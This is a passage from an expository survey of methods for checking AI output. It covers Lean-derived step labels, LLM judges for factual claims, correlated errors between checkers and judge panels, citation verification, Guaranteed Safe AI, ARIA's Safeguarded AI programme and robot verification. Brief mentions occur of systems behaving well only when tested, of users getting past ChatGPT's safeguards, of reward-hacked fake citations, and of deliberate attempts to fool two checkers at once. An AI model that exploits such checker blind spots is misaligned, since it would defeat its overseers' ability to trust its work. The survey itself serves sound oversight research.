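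A safer arrangement is to have people and a different model check the proofs after the search has finished. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the IMO 2026 problems. Each proof was audited by a model other than the one that wrote it, three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits, and the system writing the proofs received none of the grades. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both agent set-ups tested.

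### Step labels from Lean

A grader trained on its own labels keeps missing the errors it already misses, and human labels are expensive. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, get labels from the proof assistant Lean instead. They had Claude models prove about 17,800 theorems, writing every step once in prose and once in Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean, because they would have used it to fix the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect.

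Lean then checks the formal steps in order. Prose steps before the first failure are labelled "correct", and the failing step and all later steps are labelled "incorrect". A formal step can also fail because of a mistake in the Lean code when the mathematics is correct, so another call to a model reads the error message, tries once to fix any such mistake and classifies the failure. After filtering, 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps remained. The verifier trained on them receives only the prose.

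The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these labels and another copy of it on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. On 200 held-out proofs, the original model labelled every step correctly 48.2% of the time. Training on the human labels raised this to 60.3%, and training on the Lean labels to 74.7%. The held-out proofs came from the same process as the Lean training data, which favours the Lean-trained model, but it also did better on three of four outside tests. The exception was a test of short solutions like those people had labelled.

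This does not yet show that Lean's labels are better than human ones. The human labels were for short solutions with final answers, so some of the gain may come from training on proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a model on the same proofs with labels from an AI judge, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

The practical gain was also modest when the verifiers chose among proofs that people had graded. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the Lean-trained verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels and 32.4% for random choice.

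The Lean labels are not fully independent of AI judgment, because a Lean failure shows only that one formal version of a step did not work, and a model has to decide whether the mathematics was at fault. In a blind audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Most of the disputed failures came from the formal code. The researchers removed the kinds of failure where this was most common, but in each of the two largest remaining groups the judge still considered 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps to be sound.

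Training also did not make the verifier as reliable as Lean. One proof of an inequality relied on an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Lean and all four large commercial models that the researchers tested rejected the step. But a version of the verifier that had trained for longer, partly on earlier data, accepted the whole proof.

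## A second language model checking factual claims

To check a biography or market report automatically, people usually have a second language model compare it with published sources, since such texts have no proof to check and usually no answer key. Researchers call a language model that grades or accepts another model's output an *LLM judge*.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer usually mixes right and wrong statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead checks an answer's *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Mary I was Queen of England and Ireland from July 1553" contains three: she was Queen of England, she was Queen of Ireland, and her reign began in July 1553. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source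 supports.

The researchers first had people do the checking. They collected biographies of 183 people from three AI systems and paid freelancers to compare each fact with Wikipedia. Where two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. But this cost about $4 per biography. The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. These are the scores that different checkers gave the three systems:

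| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| A small LLaMA model with passages, plus a test of how likely the fact's wording is | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

Without passages, ChatGPT accepted almost twice as many of InstructGPT's facts as people did.

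Min and colleagues report that their automatic score comes within 2 points of the human score, but only if the user picks the best checker for each system. This figure describes the accuracy of the total, not of individual verdicts. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than the LLaMA-based checker, but most of its mistakes were false acceptances, so its totals tended to be too high. The LLaMA-based checker's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. A checker that wrongly accepts 10 facts in 100 and wrongly rejects 10 others still gets the total right. An accurate total is enough to rank AI systems, but not to tell a reader whether a particular statement is right.

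The score also ignores omissions. A biography could leave out the most important event in a person's life and still get full marks.

*ElementCheck* (2026) describes several later checkers that kept this design but changed parts of it. SAFE, from 2024, has a language model write web searches for each fact, so it isn't limited to Wikipedia. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against a source. FaStFact saves money by searching only when the model isn't already confident. *LLMpedia* (2026) searches a fixed list of 133 websites, because Wikipedia had no article on 43% of its subjects and an open web search would bring in poor sources.

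Recent judges still make many mistakes even when given the right document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from eleven datasets. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%, and the three judges scored 77.5% to 79.5%. They wrongly flagged 15% of the supported claims, which implies that they missed more than a quarter of the unsupported ones. All three models have stronger successors, which may do better. But a complete checker also has to split the answer into claims correctly and find the right document, and it can make mistakes at either step.

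### Supported claims and true claims

Min and colleagues deliberately ask whether a source supports a fact, not whether the fact is true, because sources can conflict and users differ in which ones they trust. The two questions can have different answers:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | An ordinary good citation | Wikipedia's text credited a film with winning its director several debut awards, but it had won him one |
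| **The source does not support it** | Synopsys acquired Ansys for $35 billion, but the cited page never existed | An AI-written report said that the UK competition authority closed an Amazon case in February 2024, but the cited page gives 3 November |

The Wikipedia case comes from Min and colleagues. The other two come from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written investment reports, which found that readers could not verify 10% to 20% of the claims from their citations. The presence of a citation may also be weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In Min and colleagues' data, PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

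A checker can give separate verdicts on whether a citation supports a claim and whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026), which evaluates long research reports, instructs its judge to decide the first using only the cited source, then the second using all the evidence it has. A good source found later can establish that the claim is true, but it cannot change the verdict on the original citation. The judge must not treat a page it can't open as a contradiction.

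Sometimes no source settles whether a claim is true. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper from the encyclopedia project mentioned above, checked 20,092 claims that a language model had written about 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims marked true fell from 94% to 56%. The share marked false stayed under 2%, and nearly all the rest were marked "unverifiable". A checker that can only accept or reject claims would have to guess on these. Because an unverifiable claim may well be false, the results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the model was not asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects.

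### What the judge has to see

Kumar and colleagues describe an error that nobody could spot without the source. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price range per square foot.

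Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy on the 1,100 claims was only 56.5% to 58.7%. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source. The three judges' scores differed by about two points at most, although the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

A judge without a source may check a claim against its own answer. In a question-answering test, a judge given only the answers flagged 20% of the correct ones, but it flagged 54% when also given the questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and then reject anything different. This explanation is uncertain because the instructions for the two conditions also differed slightly. If it is right, such a judge reports only whether a claim matches its own answer and adds no evidence.

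Giving the judge other material in addition to the source can make it reject more correct sentences. When checking news summaries, the judge wrongly rejected 80% of correct sentences without the article and 31% with it. But when the researchers added a good human-written summary next to the article, the rate went back up to 70%. Two good summaries of an article may select different facts, and the judge seems to have rejected sentences because the human summary didn't mention their facts. Giving the judge the correct answer did help on questions that have only one.

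When the judge was given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the full text but raised somewhat more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Acting on feedback from a badly informed judge can be worse than having no judge. In another test, models wrote texts that had to satisfy a list of requirements, then revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the requirements. The share of requirements satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%.

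Some of the details deserve caution. The researchers, who work at a company called Hosho, tested 81 predictions they had written down in advance, and only 32 met the thresholds they had set. But showing the judge the source helped in all eleven datasets.

### When two checkers accept the same false claim

Better evidence makes a single judge more accurate. Another common remedy is to add a second judge, which helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim as

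p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-acceptance rates, and ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors. ρ is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same claims. The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from correlation, ρ times the product of the two errors' standard deviations.

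Suppose that one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. The chance term is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.218, so with ρ = 0.3 the second term is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 0.020. Out of 1,000 false claims, the two checkers would both accept:

| Correlation between errors | Share accepted by both | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5 |
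| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 25 |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 5% | 50 |

The better checker alone would accept 50. Adding the other one gets rid of nine-tenths of these if the errors are independent, but only about half at a correlation of 0.3. In the last row it achieves nothing, because it accepts every false claim that the better checker accepts. (The correlation can't reach 1 here, since one checker makes twice as many errors as the other.)

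These figures describe ordinary mistakes, not deliberate attempts to fool both checkers, like the false Collatz disproof.

### Whether a different model family helps

People often choose a second checker from another developer in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on five datasets with 15 openly available models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether each claim was true. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. They compared families using the probes, so those results may not carry over exactly to written verdicts.

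With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted hardly changed (9.8% and 8.9%). With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The gain was so small because using a different family reduced only the correlation term in the formula, not the chance term. Gorbett and colleagues calculated both terms for the three families that had more than one model. With the first type of probe, the correlation term fell from 4.9% within families to 3.8% across them. The chance term, which was high because the models made a lot of mistakes, was about 5% in both cases.

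Accuracy can therefore matter as much as diversity. In the earlier example, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce the share of false claims that both checkers accept from about 2.5% to 1.8%. Halving the weaker checker's error rate, from 10% to 5%, would reduce that share to 1.7% with the correlation unchanged. Similarly, two models' probes shared fewer false acceptances than their yes-or-no answers did (9.1% versus 13.3%, after adjusting for how often each said yes). Nearly all of that improvement came from the probes being more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the yes-or-no answers.

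The overlap for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a second checker would do better to measure a pair's overlap than to rely on the developers' names. The study also leaves out much of what happens in practice, because the models judged ready-made claims and did not reason before answering. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

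### A test that needs no answer key

Measuring the overlap normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without that knowledge. They present each claim together with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

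Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both checkers also accept the true claim. The test detects these six, which shows that the shared false-acceptance rate is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The test misses these four because a checker that gets a pair backwards is as consistent as one that gets it right.

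Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish an error both checkers share from a right answer they share. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair that both checkers had judged consistently would turn a shared error into a shared right answer without changing the verdicts. Additional assumptions could get around this, for instance that the checkers' errors are independent, but that independence is what is in doubt.

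For the models' yes-or-no answers, the test detected 71% to 98% of shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset. These rates were high partly because the models answered yes too readily. After the researchers corrected for that, the test detected 30% to 78%. It is weakest on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the checkers people would most like to use. It also depends on each pair containing one true and one false claim, which whoever writes the opposites has to ensure.

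### Better models make more similar mistakes

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

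Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models agreed more by this measure. Harder questions explained little of this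 trend, and the cause remains unclear.

Better checkers can together let fewer false claims through even if their errors are more correlated. In the earlier example, checkers with false-acceptance rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3 both accepted about 2.5% of false claims. If progress halved both rates and raised the correlation to 0.5, they would both accept about 1.8%. But the weaker checker would catch only about a quarter of the false claims that got past the better one, down from about half.

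### Judges favour models like themselves

Shared mistakes also distort judges' grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. If the judge and another model choose the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

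A judge can show favouritism without recognising its own writing. Goel and colleagues show that leaving the judge's own model out of the ranking, as public leaderboards often do, isn't enough to prevent this. They had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

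All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with adjusted correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. This fits the finding in the opening section that models are especially likely to accept their own wrong answers. But the judges in these tests relied only on their own knowledge, so a judge given a good source should favour similar models less.

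### Panels of judges

Adding more judges and taking a majority vote may help less than the number of judges suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a result by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

A standard formula shows how correlated errors limit the benefit of adding judges. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, averaging n judges reduces random error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With ρ = 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more helps little, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3. If every judge shares a misconception, they will all reach the same wrong verdict.

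Judges with a different design may also follow this pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three ordinary LLM judges with two *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing out any reasoning. The judges assessed essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. The LLM judges repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, and 86.5% of those made by the other, Perplexity's Decider. Independent errors would have matched 50.3% and 47.9% of the time, respectively.

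Many of these criteria, such as essay quality, are matters of degree, so the "errors" are differences from human ratings. The models may agree partly because the human raters followed unstated conventions that no model knew about. The result is weaker evidence about factual claims, but it shows that a very different kind of model can still err on the same items.

This limits the value of a *cascade*, in which a cheap judge decides the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence thresholds. Cascades do save money. Debate between two AIs, covered in a later section, is meant to expose errors in another way.

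### What to leave to fixed rules

The main argument for LLM judges is that they can check far more text than people can. In 2023, Min and colleagues' automatic checker scored 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. The three LLM judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study each gave about 5,000 verdicts for roughly $2 to $20. Even a judge that misses a quarter of unsupported claims finds many errors that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

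Some parts of fact-checking don't require a language model. Ordinary software can determine whether a link opens, whether a quotation appears in the cited document and whether a date falls within a given period. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can trace why. One proposal is therefore to use fixed rules wherever they suffice and a model only for the remaining questions.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) uses software to test whether the cited link opens, then language models to judge whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. In one example, the claim is that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, is a finite sum. The cited textbook is relevant but defines the series as an infinite sum, so it does not support the claim, an error that a link checker could not have caught.

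Citations are a good place to compare rules with models, because other researchers have measured both. After the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a major meeting on machine learning, the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested checkers on 2,526 citations, some genuine and some with faults such as an invented title or the wrong authors. They consider 2% a realistic share of faulty citations. Applying their error rates to 1,000 citations, 20 of them faulty, gives:

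| Checker | Faulty citations caught, of 20 | Good citations wrongly flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the document's identifier (DOI) | 4 | 42 |
| GPT-5.1 without look-ups | 17 | 403 |
| GPT-5.1 with up to five database look-ups | 19 | 468 |
| Fixed rules first, then GPT-5.1 for uncertain cases | 19 | 38 |

Access to databases made GPT-5.1 flag even more good citations. It tended to flag a citation if even one database lacked it, although no database covers everything. In the combined system, a rule-based program confirms or rejects the citations it can and passes only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1. Other models did better alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the faulty citations and flagged 16% of the good ones.

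The combined system's result is probably too favourable, because the researchers developed its rules alongside the benchmark. Even if that result held, only about one in three of its flags would be right, because good citations are much more common than faulty ones. The researchers recommend having a person review every flag, since each one amounts to an accusation against a named author.

Rule-based checks can also do much worse. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic look-up agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its databases, and it could not judge whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers therefore gave the 31,980 citations that the look-up had not confirmed to a language model with web search. They accepted the confirmed ones without further review,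 which had worked on earlier data but failed on the new set.

The two studies also define a faulty citation differently. A real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as faulty in *HALLMARK* but as real in the other study. *HALLMARK* reports that reclassifying such cases changes which checker ranks first. A fixed rule applies its definition consistently, but people still have to agree on the definition.

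Requiring quotations is one way to combine the two approaches. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) required an exact quotation from the source for every quantitative claim in a set of grading criteria. Five of the fifteen claims failed the first check, even though the author had read the sources and written the claims carefully. One contradicted its source, and the other four were broader than the evidence. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but a person or a model still has to decide whether it supports the whole claim. An LLM judge seems best suited to this narrower question, because it is given the relevant passage and has less need to rely on its own beliefs.

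## Checking actions against a formal model of the world: Guaranteed Safe AI

An LLM judge can check a claim against an existing document. Checking an action that an AI system proposes, such as steering a car or setting the current in a charger, requires predicting its effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes checking the action against a mathematical model of those effects. The paper's 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

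Guaranteed Safe AI has three parts. A *world model* describes how actions lead to outcomes, drawing on physics or other sciences. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* must prove that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works internally.

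Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Tests also can't easily rule out that a system behaves well only when it recognises it is being tested.

### A battery charger with a proof

Suppose an AI system controls a charger and tries to fill a battery quickly. A higher current charges the battery faster but also heats it more, and too much heat can damage it or start a fire. With numbers invented for illustration, the three parts could look like this:

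- **World model.** A current of I amps generates I²R watts of heat in a battery with internal resistance R. The battery loses h watts for each degree by which it is warmer than the room. Batteries and rooms vary, so the model gives limits instead of exact values: R is at most 0.05 ohms, h is at least 0.1 watts per degree, and the room is never above 30 °C.
- **Specification.** The battery must never get hotter than 45 °C.
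- **Verifier.** A program accepts a proposed current only if it can prove that the battery will stay within the limit.

The AI system proposes 5 amps for a battery at 25 °C. This generates at most 5² × 0.05 = 1.25 watts of heat. If the battery reached 42.5 °C, it would be at least 12.5 degrees warmer than the room, so it would lose at least 1.25 watts. It would then be losing heat at least as fast as it gained it, so it could not get any hotter. The verifier accepts the proposal.

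Charging at 6 amps could generate 1.8 watts of heat, and in the worst case the battery would keep warming until it approached 48 °C, so the verifier rejects this current. For many batteries this is a false rejection. For example, a battery with a resistance of 0.03 ohms that loses 0.15 watts per degree would level off at about 37 °C.

The proof covers every combination of values within the limits and any length of charging, which no number of test charges could do. But if somebody charged the battery in a car at 40 °C, one of the proof's assumptions would be false. The proof would still be valid, but the same 5 amps could heat the battery to 52.5 °C.

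Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong. In this example, a thermometer reading above 30 °C could make a simple backup controller take over and stop the charging. Some systems, such as a moving self-driving car, can't safely be switched off, so they need a backup that can bring them to a safe state.

### Weaker and stronger versions

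The proposal covers a family of methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weakest version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
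| Specification (levels 0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state formally | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: a tool that automatically searches for inputs that make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The battery example has a Level 3 specification and a Level 10 proof. Its world model would be at Level 3 if battery experts had audited it. A Level 1 world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and a Level 2 model is a learned probability distribution over possible causal models. (Bengio's Scientist AI, the subject of the next section, relies on a learned probabilistic predictor.) Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a valid simplification of fundamental physics.

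Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. At Level 8, the verifier searches through possible situations and can state how much it has not covered. At Level 9, it produces an upper limit on the probability of failure, and this limit is certain to hold within the model. For formal proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient even if the proof is too long to read, because a few hundred lines of code can check it.

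Specifications become much harder to write for general-purpose systems. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a formal definition of harm. As a starting point, the paper proposes that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Somebody still has to choose the default. If a charger stops at 80% to protect the battery and the phone dies during an emergency call, whether the charger caused harm depends on whether the default is a full battery. Even a simple specification can fail to capture what its writer intended, as some formal statements of theorems do. The 45 °C rule, for example, doesn't forbid overcharging.

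### How model error limits the guarantee

If, in the model, one battery in a million exceeds the limit on resistance, the verifier can prove only that the risk of overheating is at most one in a million. We call this proved risk ε.

The model may also be wrong about how often things happen. A standard measure of this error is the *total variation distance*, δ, which is the largest difference between any event's real probability and its probability in the model. The real probability of overheating is therefore at most δ higher than in the model, so the real risk is at most ε + δ.

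| Proved risk (ε) | Model error (δ) | Limit on the real risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| One in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.0101% |

Making the proved risk a thousand times smaller barely changes the limit, while making the model error a hundred times smaller reduces it almost a hundredfold. With a model error of 1%, the proof adds little, because about 300 test charges without overheating would support the same 1% limit at 95% confidence, at least for conditions like those in the tests.

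The real risk may be far below the limit, because the limit assumes that all of the model's error falls on the dangerous event. A model that is wrong about how long charging takes could still be right about overheating. Engineers mainly need evidence that the model is accurate about the outcomes the specification forbids. That evidence has to come from measurements, since a proof within the model can't show how far the model is from reality.

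The model's errors also add up over time. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, so a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but the risk still accumulates over many periods unless somebody uses new observations to correct the model.

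### Objections and replies

Critics of the proposal point out that a proof applies to a symbolic description, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. For example, engineers formally checked some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. These checks could rule out certain bugs in the code, but they could not prove that the rover would land safely.

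The critics think the gap is widest for the dangers that people most want to rule out. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that checks whether the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence is below a set limit. They argue that to predict what an unfamiliar virus would do to a person, the model would have to simulate a human body in detail, starting from accurate data about that body. A leading whole-cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified bacterium, while a human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells.

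Defenders reply that a useful guarantee can be much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This would mostly require comparing sequences with a list, so nobody would have to simulate a body. It seems much more feasible, but it would not stop somebody from making a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. The objection is therefore much stronger against the broad guarantees the paper proposes than against this narrow one.

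Even the narrow version needs evidence that the machine in the laboratory matches the design in the proof and that nobody has tampered with it. The paper proposes building systems from simple components, down to sensors and chips, that come with their own proofs and reveal tampering. Critics expect that users would still need to inspect the hardware regularly.

Critics also doubt that anybody can model human minds well enough to prove that an AI system won't do harm by manipulating people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour probably can't be both highly accurate and understandable. They would instead have the model list everything that people might do, without assigning probabilities, and require the system to be safe in every case. The battery's owner, for instance, might unplug it at any moment.

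Robot researchers already use this approach for people's movements. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, describes SaRA, a system that calculates every position a nearby person could reach while the robot carries out its plan. A robot that stays clear of all those positions doesn't need to know what the person intends. This works because people can move only so far in a second. Nothing comparable limits how people might react to a message from a chatbot. Almost any message could provoke some harmful reaction, so a verifier that considered every possible reaction would have to reject nearly all messages.

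Critics also complain that advocates use narrow, well-understood systems to show that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general ones to show that guarantees are necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues connect the two kinds of system by arguing that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for a sufficiently accurate model to exist. But the only such model might be inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can audit.

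They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because anybody who reads the battery model can ask what happens in a hot car. But stating the assumptions doesn't make them true, and the word "guaranteed" may lead people to forget them.

The guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks whether the conditions hold. It therefore seems unfair to argue, as some critics who like the idea of monitoring do, that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The more serious problem is that a monitor can respond only to what it measures, and only if there is time. For example, a damaged battery with an internal short circuit could overheat before the charger reacted, and cutting off the current might not stop it.

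### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple became director of a programme to develop these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan included specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools for modelling and proof. A June 2025 call for applicants, listed in DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), set aside £18 million for a single team to carry out a phase of this work.

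ARIA later cancelled that part. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so quickly that the money would be better spent on broadening the tools. In 2026 the agency also decided to focus the programme's applications mainly on cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The updated plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, still includes uses such as balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

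The programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control. Much of the research it funds is about the mathematical languages this would need. For example, a group at the University of Oxford is working on formal certificates for AI agents that act in the world, and one at the University of York is developing a general framework for modelling and verifying systems that involve chance. ARIA still describes the full demonstration as a goal.

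The change of plan looks reasonable because AI systems have become good at writing formal proofs. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues had to sketch how someone might train an expert-level system to do this. Two years later, AI systems had produced Lean proofs of 13 million and 17 million lines. Writing the proof is now less of an obstacle, but the world model and the specification remain. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because programs follow exact rules, so a model of a program can be much more accurate than a model of a human body.

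### Proofs about robots

*Reachability-based trajectory design*, a robotics method in Wan and colleagues' survey, resembles the battery example. Before the robot moves, a program calculates every state the robot could reach while following any of a family of planned movements, allowing for imperfect control. During operation, the robot considers only plans whose reachable states avoid the obstacles it has sensed. Every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop, so if no new plan passes, the robot finishes the last one that did and stays there. As with the battery, the method sometimes rejects safe plans.

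In a simulation that used recorded human movements, Thumm and Althoff applied a similar check while training a robot arm to work beside a person. The check allowed an action only if the arm could stop completely before the person could come within its range. It also helped the arm learn its task, because dangerous collisions no longer ended training attempts early.

A theorem about a robot doesn't always cover the software that controls it. In one example, So and colleagues proved that a certain mathematical function could keep a robot within a safe region indefinitely. In their experiments, they approximated the function with a neural network but did not do the extra verification that would have extended the proof to the network. Tan and colleagues provide a method for such verification in separate work.

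### Simulators and learned world models

Most checks on robots don't involve a proof. Researchers often run the robot's control program in a simulator and test whether it completed the task. The simulator has the exact position of every object, so a short program can determine whether the cup ended up on the shelf. These checks are so easy to run that researchers also use them to produce training data. MimicGen, for instance, turns a few human demonstrations into thousands of simulated attempts and keeps the ones that pass. In SimpleVLA-RL, control programs that began with one demonstration per task achieved near-perfect results when their only reward was for passing the simulator's check. A real robot has to estimate positions from its sensors, so researchers can't simply use the same check outside the simulator.

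A check of the final position also misses what happened on the way. A robot could knock over a lamp while putting the cup on the shelf. Wan and colleagues report that, in the benchmarks that score safety separately, robots that complete more tasks are not safer. Safety checks can also be wrong. One tool's check for unsafe behaviour raised an alarm in two of 50 runs in which nobody had attacked the robot.

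Simulated success also has to carry over to real robots. A method called SureSim estimates one effect of model error by running some trials both in simulation and on a real robot, then shifting the simulated success rate by the average difference. The correction applies to the control program used in those trials, so researchers would probably have to repeat the trials after retraining the robot.

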